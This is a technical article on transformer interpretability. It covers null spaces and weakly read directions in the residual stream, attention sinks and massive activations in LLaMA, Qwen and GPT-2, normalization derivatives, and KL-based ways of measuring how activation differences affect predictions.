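Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) still use the older description in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, writing that projections onto the bottom band "induce negligible logit variation". They worked with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Xu found the disproportionate effect on the prediction in instruction-tuned versions of both. Their main experiment does not depend on this claim, because it changes middle layers. They shuffled the band's components among token positions in layers 20 to 23 and measured how often the model still preferred an answer stated in a passage to the one it had learned in training. In Qwen3-8B, this rate fell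 from 88% to 22% on one dataset. Shuffling other directions that raised the loss on ordinary text by the same amount lowered the rate only to 81%. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions without a passage barely changed.

Kuleshova and colleagues conclude that the model uses the band to process context. But part of the drop could have a simpler cause, because skip connections carry the shuffled component to the final state, where, according to Xu's results, it can directly change which of two candidate answers the model chooses. Matching the average loss on ordinary text does not rule this out, because such text rarely requires a choice between two names from a passage. Repeating the experiment with the later layers' outputs frozen would show how much of the effect is direct.

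### An experiment that would decide

The most informative test would split GPT-2 Small's bottom band into the 12 directions beyond the sharp drop and the other 26, then run Xu's comparison on each group. It would use changes of equal length and a fixed normalization scale, and report the total prediction change. If the effective null space is real, changes along the last 12 directions should alter the prediction much less than random changes do. The other 26 might well behave like the bottom band in Pythia. If the last 12 also changed the prediction several times more than random directions, the null-space description would be wrong even for GPT-2 Small, the model it fits best.

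The same test in LLaMA-2 7B, with the last 40 directions separated from the other 165 in the band, would address the one open row of the table. Both accounts could be right there, because the band need not be equally sensitive throughout. Xu found that real differences between states lie more along the band's more sensitive directions. In the two Qwen3 models, with the near-zero directions excluded, these differences had 3 to 4 times the effect of random changes of the same length within the band. Entropy neurons might write along the less sensitive directions. One could test this by replacing each neuron's output with random vectors of the same length inside the last 40 directions, while holding the scale fixed. If the direct effect on the prediction rose, the neurons' small direct effect would be due to the particular directions they write along, and other writes to the same 40 directions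 could still change the prediction.

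## What attention heads and MLPs do not read

A matrix reads a direction if moving its input along that direction changes its output. Only the unembedding reads a final hidden state. A state in the middle of the network is also read by the attention heads and MLPs of every remaining layer. Each head leaves most of the residual stream unread, but the unread part stays in the stream, where other components can read it.

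### What one layer ignores

An attention head multiplies the normalized state by three matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head attends to, and the value matrix determines what it copies from them. In GPT-2 Small, each matrix has 64 rows and 768 columns (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*). A matrix with 64 rows has rank at most 64, so each head's value matrix maps a subspace of at least 704 of the 768 dimensions to zero.

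The twelve heads of a layer have different value matrices. Stacked on top of each other, these form a matrix with 768 rows. If the weights were random, this matrix would have no null space with probability one. Training could in principle create one, but nothing in the architecture forces it to. A whole layer can therefore read every dimension, although each head's value matrix discards over 90% of them.

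Many newer models have fewer key and value heads than query heads, which saves memory when generating text. Cancedda lists 64 query heads per layer for LLaMA-2 70B, but only 8 key and value heads, whose matrices have 128 rows each. Together, a layer's value matrices therefore have 1,024 rows, while the residual stream has width 8,192.

| Matrices | Rows | Width of the stream | Dimensions they must ignore |
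|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, values of one head | 64 | 768 | 704 |
| GPT-2 Small, queries, keys and values of one head | 192 | 768 | 576 |
| GPT-2 Small, values of all 12 heads | 768 | 768 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP input | 3,072 | 768 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, values of one layer | 1,024 | 8,192 | 7,168 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, keys and values of one layer | 2,048 | 8,192 | 6,144 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, queries of one layer | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0 |
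| LLaMA-2 13B, each MLP input matrix | 13,824 | 5,120 | 0 |

The queries in LLaMA-2 70B can thus read what the keys and values do not. But a query matters only if it changes the head's attention weights. At the first position, a head can attend only to that position, so its attention weight is 1 regardless of the query. The attention layer therefore ignores at least 6,144 dimensions of the normalized state at that position.

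Unlike those of attention heads, the input matrices of MLPs generically have no null space, because they have more rows than columns. An MLP may still respond very weakly to some directions, or hardly at all in a particular state because the relevant neurons are inactive, but neither is an exact invariance.

How much a head ignores in practice depends on how its matrices line up with what earlier components write. If the 64 dimensions that a value matrix reads were oriented at random, they would contain on average a twelfth of the squared length of any given vector. Trained heads that work together are better aligned than this. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured the overlap between the subspace that one head writes to and the subspaces that later heads read. Some of the largest overlaps in GPT-2 Small are between heads that attend to the previous token and the keys of induction heads, which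 use information about the previous token to copy repeated text. Two heads in layer 4 had large overlaps with the keys of many later heads.

### The joint null space of all later readers

The skip connection carries a difference past each layer whether or not that layer reads it. For the difference to stay hidden until the end, every later reader must ignore it. The directions that satisfy this condition form the joint null space

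$$N_\ell = \bigcap_r \ker M_r.$$

Here $M_r$ is each of the query, key, value and MLP input matrices of all layers from $\ell$ onwards, and the centred unembedding. Each matrix has its normalization's gain and any mean subtraction folded in, and $\ker M_r$ is its null space.

An MLP's input matrix generically has no null space of its own, so in a model with RMSNorm, the intersection of all the components' null spaces contains only the zero vector as long as one MLP remains. In a model with LayerNorm, the intersection contains only the uniform direction, which LayerNorm removes from every component's input.

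For generic weights, the uniform direction is the only fixed direction along which a middle-layer state can change without affecting the output, and this holds only in LayerNorm models. Rescaling the state can change the output, because later layers add outputs that aren't rescaled to match. Changes that shift all logits equally or lie in the unembedding's null space are guaranteed to have no effect only after the last MLP has read the state.

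Directions in the joint null space could still affect the output even if the space were larger, because they contribute to the length of the state. Suppose no later matrix reads the fourth coordinate in a model with RMSNorm, and two states are identical except that this coordinate is 3 in one and −3 in the other. They have the same length, so the next layer gives the same output for both. If that output adds 1 to the fourth coordinate, the entries become 4 and −2. The lengths now differ, so the next normalization divides the rest of the two states by different numbers. For the difference to have no effect at all, the later layers must also write nothing to the joint null space.

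### Later positions as readers

The state at one position also affects predictions at later positions through attention, which uses only that position's keys and values. The position's queries and MLPs can affect later positions only by changing the state from which a later layer computes keys and values.

The joint null space misses some exact invariances. Once the last layer's attention has computed its keys and values, no later position reads an earlier position's state again. Changing that state after this point can't affect the prediction at the end of the text, however large the change, but it can still affect the prediction at its own position.

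The state entering the last layer at one position can affect predictions at later positions only through that layer's keys and values. In LLaMA-2 70B, these are 2,048 numbers computed from a state of 8,192, so many different states must give identical predictions at later positions. The count rises to 4,096 with two layers left and 6,144 with three. With four layers left it reaches 8,192, the size of the state, and counting no longer proves that any information is lost. In GPT-2 Small, one layer's keys and values already make up 1,536 numbers, twice the width of the stream, so counting doesn't prove any loss even at the last layer.

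Whether two states are equivalent therefore depends on which prediction you compare. An analyst who checks only the last token's prediction may call a difference at an earlier position irrelevant, even though it changes the prediction at that position.

### What query-key normalization adds

Some recent models, including OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, normalize each query and key before taking their dot product. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives the common form, an RMSNorm for each head:

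$$\hat q = \frac{q\odot\gamma_q}{\mathrm{RMS}(q)}, \qquad \hat k = \frac{k\odot\gamma_k}{\mathrm{RMS}(k)}.$$

The gains $\gamma_q$ and $\gamma_k$ are the same for all tokens, and the denominators also contain the usual small constant $\epsilon$.

This normalization discards information that the one before the layer keeps. The normalized input has a fixed length, but the key computed from it does not, because a key matrix stretches some directions more than others. In ordinary attention, the lengths of queries and keys both matter. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, explain their roles by writing the score as

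$$q_i\cdot k_j = \lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert\cos\theta_{ij}.$$

Lengthening a query vector multiplies all its scores by the same factor, which sharpens the attention like a lower temperature. Lengthening a key vector increases the magnitude of that token's scores, positive or negative, for all queries.

For example, a head might compare the query $(1, 0)$ with the keys $(2, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$. If we don't divide by the square root of the dimension, the scores are 2 and 4, which give attention weights of 0.12 and 0.88. After normalization the two keys are identical, so each gets a weight of one half.

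Tao and colleagues tested whether models use key lengths by swapping the lengths between sequences at the same token position, while keeping the keys' directions. On 128 sequences of web text, this raised the loss of a standard model with 190 million parameters by 0.188. It raised the loss of the model with query-key normalization by 0.00012, as expected if normalization removes nearly all the information in the lengths. The normalized key still depends slightly on the original length because of $\epsilon$, but doubling the length of an already long key makes the normalized key about eight times less sensitive to a further length change of fixed size.

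A model may use key lengths without needing them. At 190 million parameters, the standard model had a higher validation loss than the one with query-key normalization (4.19 compared with 4.10). At 7 billion parameters, the two losses were nearly equal (2.89 and 2.90). Models trained without key lengths apparently learn to represent the necessary information in other ways.

The extra invariance is small for a state in the stream. Each key head loses only its key's length, so in a model shaped like LLaMA-2 70B, a layer's keys and values would depend on 2,040 independent numbers instead of 2,048. The state itself determines which changes to it affect only the key's length, and the value matrices and MLPs can still read those changes.

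### Filtering LLaMA-2's residual stream

The dimension counts concern exact null spaces, but researchers more often treat directions as unimportant because they have little effect on the unembedding's output. Cancedda tested whether earlier layers of LLaMA-2 use these directions. If the directions carried only noise, deleting them in the middle of the network should hardly affect the loss.

Cancedda sorted the unembedding's singular directions by singular value into 20 bands of 5% each and built filters that delete some of the bands from a vector. The test text was 405 English prompts totaling 13,268 tokens. Cancedda first filtered the output of one MLP at a time in the 40-layer 13B model. Filtering had by far the largest effects at layers 0 and 3 (counting from 0). For layer 3, the loss stayed high until the filter let through the band with the smallest singular values, so this MLP evidently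 writes something important in the directions that the unembedding reads least.

The layer-3 MLP adds a very long vector, almost entirely in the bottom band, at the first position, which always holds a special token marking the beginning of the text. The vector stays in the stream until the last few layers. In the 7B model, the layer-1 MLP adds such a vector, and in the 70B model the vector forms in two steps, at layers 2 and 8.

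Cancedda connects this vector to attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so heads can put the surplus on the first token, where it does little harm. The long vector makes that token easy to find.

### The swap experiment

Deleting the bottom band everywhere removes both the sink vector at the first position and whatever the band contains at other positions. To separate the two effects, Cancedda swapped the filtered part of the stream between prompts at the same layer and position. All prompts begin with the same special token, and the first position can attend only to itself, so its state is identical in every prompt. The swap therefore leaves the sink vector intact and replaces the band's contents at other positions with those from another prompt.

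With this exchange, restoring the bottom band no longer caused a sharp drop in loss. When Cancedda instead filtered only the first token's state, the drop was clearly visible. Cancedda concludes that the band's main function is to make attention sinks possible.

The experiment is good evidence that the large loss from deleting the band comes from the first token. It is weaker evidence about the band's other functions, because the exchange gives each position a plausible component from another text, which may do less harm than deletion. Xu points out that in Cancedda's measurements, deleting the band after the final layers raised the loss more than deleting a random subspace of the same size. No attention layer follows there, so a sink can't explain that result. Kuleshova and colleagues' shuffling experiments in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B also suggest that the band has other functions,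 which could easily go unnoticed in an average over ordinary web text.

Cancedda then kept the bottom band and deleted the five bands just before it, which make up 25% of all directions. Deleting them from the stream after layer 12 raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74, which means that the model gave the correct next token about 24% less probability on average (using the geometric mean). Later layers therefore read something in the deleted bands. Cancedda presents this as a small increase for such a large deletion, and it is small compared with the damage from losing the sink.

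Generated text shows the same contrast. When Cancedda removed only the components in the weakest 10% of both the input embedding and the unembedding after layer 3, the model answered a prompt about grizzly bears with strings of repeated letters and numbers. Removing a random 10% of directions gave repetitive but grammatical English, and removing 10% while keeping the sink gave a coherent paragraph about bears.

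It is less clear why the sink vector lies in the bottom band. Cancedda argues that what heads import from a sink should interfere as little as possible with the next prediction, but the vector's position in the band can't by itself ensure this. The unembedding doesn't read the first position's state when the model predicts later tokens. Heads pass that state to later positions through their value and output matrices, which could map a bottom-band vector to a direction the unembedding reads strongly, or map a strongly read vector into the bottom band.

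### How the sink forms

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trace the same vector through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They describe it as a set of massive activations, a few coordinates whose values exceed typical ones by several orders of magnitude. In LLaMA-2 13B, they find that the MLP of the fourth layer (layer 3 in Cancedda's numbering) writes this vector.

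The vector appears at the first position for nearly every token. Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary item there in seven models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations. Since the first token attends only to itself, each attention layer applies a fixed linear map to its normalized state, whatever the rest of the prompt. The early layers use this to steer the state towards one particular direction, $s$. For a normalized state $\tilde h$, the MLP's output in each of the large coordinates is then approximately

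$$\lambda\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2,$$

with a very large coefficient $\lambda$. Most tokens at other positions have almost no component along $s$, so the MLP does not produce the vector for them.

Normalization then makes the states of the first tokens of different prompts almost the same. A few huge coordinates dominate the length of the state, so dividing by that length shrinks the other coordinates to nearly zero. The key matrix therefore produces nearly the same key for every prompt. In heads with a sink, the queries of other tokens lie closer to this key than to ordinary keys.

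GPT-2's attention sink arises differently. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces it to the first token's position encoding, which the first layer's MLP turns into massive activations.

Two interventions on trained models support the idea that massive activations help cause attention sinks. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) deleted the first layer's MLP output at the first token in LLaMA-3 8B. The share of heads with a sink, defined as giving the first token at least 30% of their attention on average, fell from between 85% and 100% to zero. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that holding three large coordinates at zero or at their median cut attention to the first token from 0.675 to 0.049 in one test, but it also finds that the causal direction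 depends on the architecture.

But models can learn sinks without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalization on 100 billion tokens. In the table below, perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and the sink ratio measures how common sinks are across heads.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
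| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Variant with query-key normalization | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Massive activations are one way to make a sink, and standard pre-norm training favours this method. A model that learns it comes to depend on it, so deleting the massive activations after training removes the sink. A model trained under other conditions can mark the first token differently, and Cancedda's account of a vector hidden in the bottom band may not apply to it.

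Whether models need sinks also depends on when one removes them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that completely removing sinks consistently made performance worse, while weakening them moderately improved it. A model trained from the start with the right component can do without them. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, cite earlier work that multiplied each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1. This reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and made training more stable. The gate can reduce a head's output when no token is relevant, so the head no longer has to attend to a harmless token. Sun and colleagues also found that such gates removed sinks and massive activations with little effect on perplexity, provided the gate depended on the current state.

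### Directions that the network uses and then clears

The sink vector is also an example of a difference that disappears from the stream after having its effect. In LLaMA-2 13B, Sun and colleagues found that two of the last three attention and MLP blocks cancel the vector by writing large values of the opposite sign into the same coordinates. Intermediate layers change these coordinates by only a hundredth to a thousandth as much. Cancedda also found that MLPs and attention heads in the last few layers erase the vector, then replace it with one that encodes the model's prediction for the start of a text.

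Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components delete information from the residual stream once later layers no longer need it. Suppose an early component writes $v$, a middle layer reads it, and a late component writes $-v$. The two writes cancel, so $v$ is absent from the final hidden state, but the middle layer's output remains. An analyst who compares only final states would miss the difference $v$, and one who compares only middle states could wrongly expect the unembedding to read it.

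Clearing also makes direct logit attribution misleading. If $v$ would raise a token's logit by 2, the method gives the early component a score of 2 and the late one a score of −2. These scores correctly sum to zero, but the early component may affect the prediction only through the middle layer that read $v$.

The late component may write $-v$ in response to $v$, or it may write $-v$ regardless. Deleting the early component's output distinguishes the two cases. If the late component responds to $v$, the final state will contain neither vector; otherwise, a large uncancelled $-v$ will remain. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the MLP output that starts the sink in LLaMA-3 8B, the first token's state stayed within about twice the length of other tokens' states. This suggests that the late layers respond to the sink vector, because a fixed correction would have left a very long state.

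Clearing a large coordinate can also restore differences that it had made small after normalization. Take the states $(2000, 10, 0)$ and $(2000, 0, 10)$ in a model with RMSNorm. They are about 14 apart, but only 0.012 apart after normalization, so layers that read these states receive nearly identical inputs. If a late layer then adds $(-2000, 0, 0)$ to both, the states become $(0, 10, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 10)$. They are still about 14 apart, but the distance after normalization is 2.4, about 200 times the earlier distance.

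## Measuring how much of an activation difference reaches the prediction

The distance between two final hidden states is a poor guide to how much their predictions differ, because normalization, the unembedding and the softmax each discard part of the difference. For small differences, one formula accounts for all three effects. Differences between real states are usually too large for the formula to be accurate, so an analyst has to remove the discarded parts one at a time and recompute the prediction each time.

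### One formula for small changes

Let $\delta$ be a small change to the final hidden state $h$, and let $p$ be the prediction before the change. The prediction change is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J\,\delta.$$

The matrix $J$ is the derivative of the logits with respect to the state, so $J\delta$ is the vector of logit changes. $J$ equals $W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,N$, where $N$ is the derivative of the normalization without its gain. The formula is the Fisher term of these logit changes. The matrix in brackets maps a constant shift of the logits to zero because the probabilities sum to 1.

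The KL divergence has no first-order term in $\delta$, because it is never negative and equals zero at $\delta = 0$. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses this fact to show that the formula gives the exact second derivative of the KL divergence at $\delta = 0$, even when $J$ covers many layers. The curvature of those layers appears only in a term multiplied by a gradient that is zero at that point. The formula therefore also works for a middle layer, with $J$ as the derivative of the logits with respect to that layer's activations.

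The loss on the actual next token does have a first-order term. If $y$ is 1 for that token and 0 for all others, Xu gives the change in loss as

$$\Delta\mathrm{loss} = D_{\mathrm{KL}} + (p-y)\cdot\Delta z,$$

where $\Delta z$ is the change in the logits. The extra term can have either sign, and it averages to zero only if the next token is drawn from the model's own prediction. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, tested both quantities on middle layers. The formula predicted the KL divergence well once the changes were large enough to have a measurable effect, but the first-order term dominated the change in loss. A direction can therefore look important on one text merely because it happened to raise or lower the probability of the right word.

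### The derivative of the normalization

LayerNorm divides the centred state $Ph$ by its standard deviation $\sigma$. A small change $\delta$ changes the centred state by $P\delta$ and the standard deviation by $(c\cdot\delta)/\sqrt d$, where $c$ is the unit vector along $Ph$ and $d$ is the width. The quotient rule then gives the derivative stated earlier, here as a matrix:

$$N_{\mathrm{LN}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top - cc^\top\right).$$

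RMSNorm has no mean subtraction. With $\rho$ as the root mean square of the state and $r$ as the unit vector along it,

$$N_{\mathrm{RMS}} = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(I - rr^\top\right).$$

*KiteNorm* (2026) proves that the two terms subtracted in the LayerNorm formula are projections onto orthogonal directions. LayerNorm's derivative therefore removes exactly two dimensions and multiplies all others by $1/\sigma$. RMSNorm's derivative removes only the radial dimension, and *Chaos in reason* (2026) also writes it this way. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) gives the RMSNorm derivative entry by entry. If $n$ is the normalized state, raising input entry $j$ changes a different output entry $i$ in proportion to $-n_i n_j/d$, so raising an already large entry shrinks all the others.

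The formula for the prediction change is zero in the following directions:

- the uniform direction, with LayerNorm only, because $N_{\mathrm{LN}}\mathbf 1 = 0$
- the centred state itself with LayerNorm, or the uncentred state with RMSNorm
- any null direction of the centred unembedding (with the gain folded in) that is orthogonal to that state.

The last condition matters because adding a null direction that isn't orthogonal to the state changes the state's length to first order. This rescales all the logits, as entropy neurons do.

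Because of the constant $\epsilon$, normalization does not quite cancel a radial change. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) finds that in LayerNorm, $\epsilon$ multiplies the term $cc^\top$ by $s/(s+\epsilon)$, where $s$ is the variance. The same factor applies to RMSNorm, with the mean square as $s$. For a Llama-3-8B state of average length, about 0.03% of a radial change remains after normalization.

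Holding the scale fixed removes the $cc^\top$ term. *Transforming Rank* (2026) uses this as a control for RMSNorm, since it leaves the output the same but makes the derivative only rescale, without removing any direction. In the toy model, the centred unembedding uses only the component along $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$, and 80% of this direction's squared length lies along the state $x = (3, 1, -1, -3)$. For a small step in this direction, holding the scale fixed therefore overstates the change in the centred logits by a factor of 5 and the KL divergence by a factor of 25.

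### Why the formula fails for large changes

The toy write $(2, -2, -2, 2)$ is orthogonal to $x$ and lies in the null space of the unembedding, so the formula predicts no effect. The actual KL divergence is 0.024, because the write lengthens the state and so lowers confidence, as in the earlier example. The formula misses this effect because a small step orthogonal to a vector lengthens it only to second order. The change in the logits therefore scales with the square of the step size, and the KL divergence scales with the fourth power.

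The softmax introduces a separate error. For a logit change $\Delta z$ of any size, the exact divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 (1-s)\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_s}(\Delta z)\,ds, \qquad p_s = \mathrm{softmax}(z + s\,\Delta z).$$

The variance uses the probabilities at every point along the path. The local formula uses the starting probabilities throughout, so it gives almost no weight to a token that starts out improbable and becomes the most probable.

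One can still cover a large distance by taking small steps and recomputing $J$ and $p$ after each one. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to steer a model by changing a middle-layer activation to produce a desired output. The method looks for the change that shifts a chosen feature of the output, such as "run" becoming "runs", while changing the rest of the prediction as little as possible.

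The control used the same method but measured the size of a change by its Euclidean length. Its side effects on unrelated tokens, measured by KL divergence, were larger than the formula-based method's by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. The formula-based method did better in 70% to 87% of cases. This is good evidence that Euclidean length is the wrong measure of an intervention's size, though the tests covered only three kinds of English verb endings and, in the two larger models, only early and middle layers.

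### Comparing two real states

For two final hidden states, it is better to compute exact predictions than to rely on the local formula:

1. Compute both predictions and the KL divergence between them.
2. In a LayerNorm model, subtract its mean from each state.
3. Rescale the second state so that its standard deviation (its root mean square with RMSNorm) matches the first state's. Apart from $\epsilon$, the predictions should not have changed up to this point.
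4. Fold the gain into the unembedding, centre it over the vocabulary and compute its singular directions. Take out the part of the remaining difference that lies in the null space of the centred matrix, including any part that shifts all logits equally. In most trained models there will be nothing to take out.
5. Split the rest by singular band.
6. Add each part to the first state on its own and measure the KL divergence, once with the scale held fixed and once with the scale recomputed.

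In the toy model, take $x = (3, 1, -1, -3)$ and $y = (11, 3, -1, 7)$. They are 12.96 apart, and $y$ gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. The KL divergence from the prediction at $x$ is 0.110. Subtracting the mean of 5 from $y$ gives $(6, -2, -6, 2)$ and reduces the distance to 8.25. Halving the result gives $(3, -1, -3, 1)$, which has the same scale as $x$ and is 4.90 from it. The remaining difference, $(0, -2, -2, 4)$, has three parts.

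| Part added to $x$ | Vector | Length | KL, scale held fixed | KL, scale recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shift of all logits | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Direction that the centred unembedding reads | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0.110 | 0.016 |
| Null direction of the original unembedding | (2, −2, −2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 0.024 |
| All three | (0, −2, −2, 4) | 4.90 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

The three separate effects add up to only 0.044 when the scale is recomputed, because normalization is nonlinear. The part that the unembedding reads lowers the model's confidence, but it also shortens the state, and dividing by the smaller scale undoes most of the drop in confidence. In the full difference, the null part restores the length, so the drop remains.

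Adding the parts one at a time always gives the right total, but each part's contribution depends on the order in which they are added. Adding the shared shift last, for example, lowers the divergence from 0.133 to 0.110, so its contribution would be negative.

The fixed-scale column adds up only because the toy model has a single direction that affects the prediction. In a real model, two bands can affect the prediction of the same tokens, and their effects then reinforce or cancel each other. The divergence also depends on the order of the two states, and is 0.145 when measured from the prediction at $y$ instead.

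The local formula is inaccurate for this pair. It gives 0.003 for the difference after the means and scales are matched and 0.013 for the original difference, although matching them does not change the predictions. The two values differ because $y$ is stretched along its own direction and not along that of $x$. Using the actual logit changes in the Fisher term gives 0.079, so most of the error comes from linearizing the normalization and the rest from the softmax.

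In trained models, the two ends of the spectrum are likely to contain much of the difference between states. Xu measured the variance of the residual stream after each of the two blocks before the last one, normalizing the states as the final layer would. Averaged over both places, the bottom band contained 1.5 to 6.6 times its share of the variance, and the top band 1.3 to 3.4 times. A long bottom-band part is therefore normal. Comparing its KL divergence with that of random changes of the same length is a fairer way to judge its importance.

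Recomputing the scale multiplies all the logits by one factor, apart from biases, which can lower the model's confidence generally. To separate this effect from a change in which tokens the model favours, Xu removed the component of each logit change parallel to the original logits. The bottom band's Fisher term still exceeded the random one in every model, so the band's effect was not just a change of temperature.

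### Telling an invariance from a flat region

When a change to an activation has no measurable effect on the output, the cause may be an exact invariance, or it may be that the trained network's output barely changes near that activation. Three tests help tell these cases apart.

One way to tell an exact invariance from a flat region is to make the change much larger. Adding a million to every entry has no more effect on a LayerNorm model than adding one, apart from rounding, whereas a large enough change moves the activation out of a flat region. For a null direction of the unembedding, the test must hold the normalization scale fixed, because a large enough change along that direction will dominate the normalization. A radial change, which rescales the activation, must keep the scaling factor positive.

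The test can also mislead if it extends the change in only one direction. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* reports that hundreds or thousands of gates switch sign on the path between two prompts, even when the path crosses only one boundary between regions. Many gates can therefore switch inside a region, and a path that stays within one region can be long.

Another test is to apply the change to other inputs. A vector along the uniform direction or in the null space should again have no effect, while a radial change has to be made by rescaling the new state. If a correctly applied change alters the output on a new input, the output was probably only locally flat around the original input.

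The most informative test of a change in a middle layer is to recompute the later layers and compare their outputs with the originals. If normalization removes the change, these outputs stay the same. In a flat region, they differ at first, but the differences shrink or cancel in subsequent layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite earlier work that found flat regions more pronounced when more layers lie between the change and the measurement. LayerNorm's invariance to the mean, however, needs only one layer and doesn't get stronger with depth.

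These tests matter for the local formula too, because a direction can be null at one state but not at others. Mudarisov and colleagues used the formula to separate middle-layer changes with a large predicted effect from those with almost none. At almost every layer, changes of equal length had effects that differed by orders of magnitude, and there were far fewer sensitive directions than the model's width.

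Part of this result follows from counting dimensions. Mudarisov and colleagues treat the states at all positions as one long vector but look at only one prediction. With 128 tokens and a width of 4,096, that vector has 524,288 entries, which affect the prediction only through a single final state of 4,096 entries. At least 520,192 directions must therefore have no first-order effect. Most of them are not exact invariances, because the states that share a prediction generally form a curved set, and a straight line soon leaves it.

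### Distance, cosine similarity and reconstruction error

Euclidean distance includes all the differences that the model discards. In the toy pair, the squared distance is 168. The difference in means contributes 100, and matching the scales removes another 44. Of the remaining 24, only 4 lies along the direction that the centred unembedding reads, about 2% of the total.

Cosine similarity ignores the scale of both states, so it suits a final RMSNorm better. Before the gain, the squared distance between two normalized states is $2d(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. For LayerNorm, this holds only if the angle is measured after subtracting each state's mean. The toy states have a cosine of 0.27 before centring and 0.40 after. Adding 10 to every entry of both states raises the uncentred cosine to 0.96 without changing either prediction.

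Even after centring, cosine similarity weights all remaining directions equally, though the gain and the unembedding scale them by different amounts. Weighting directions by how far they move the logits accounts for the gain and the unembedding but still counts every token equally. Xu shows that the "causal inner product", which Park, Choe and Veitch proposed as an alternative in 2024, amounts to the logit distance divided by the vocabulary size. It would therefore also undervalue the bottom band. Xu expects the same problem in linear CKA, a common measure for comparing representations, but did not test this.

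Reconstruction error is also a squared distance. Researchers use it to judge sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an experiment by Gurnee that replaced an early-layer activation with its reconstruction. This changed the prediction more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original. So errors of equal size can affect the prediction differently, and an autoencoder with a small error may still lose information that the prediction depends on. Since the experiment changed an early layer, the learned flatness around real states could explain why the random vectors had less effect.

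Distances are even harder to compare between models. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models give identical logits and their states and unembeddings span all dimensions, an invertible affine map relates the vectors that enter their unembeddings. Such a map can stretch distances. For example, multiplying one gain entry by 100 and dividing the matching column of the unembedding by 100 leaves every logit unchanged but moves the states after the gain 100 times further apart along that coordinate. Comparing states before the gain avoids this particular ambiguity.

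If the outputs agree only approximately, the states need not be similar at all. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that a small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee similar representations. Lee and Kondor do derive approximate alignment, but from approximate agreement between the logits. These results are compatible because the KL divergence can be small while the logits of very unlikely tokens differ widely.

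### A few very large coordinates

A few coordinates can determine most of a similarity score. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) showed this for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, using random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed over 99% of the average cosine similarity. One of these coordinates had an average value of 180, while the other coordinates averaged close to zero.

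A large constant value raises every cosine but can't by itself determine which pairs are more similar than others. Removing the top coordinates and recomputing the similarities tests how much those coordinates affect the differences between pairs. In GPT-2's last layer, the new similarities explained 82% of the variance in the original ones with one coordinate removed, and only 23% with three removed. In XLNet's last layer, they explained 3% with one coordinate removed. The conclusions were similar for Euclidean distance.

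They then set individual coordinates to zero and used KL divergence to measure how much the predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated similarity did not dominate the predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. They zeroed a coordinate's gain and bias, which removes it only after the division by the standard deviation, so the measurement omits its effect on the scale. They suggest standardizing each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over a dataset. This brought cosine similarity closer to human judgments of word similarity, but it weights coordinates by how much they vary in the data, not by how much they affect the prediction.

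Newer work finds that large coordinates in the last layer often do affect the prediction. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for coordinates whose values are among the most extreme 1% for at least half of 50,000 text fragments, set them to zero, and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly.

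| Model | Coordinates set to zero | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

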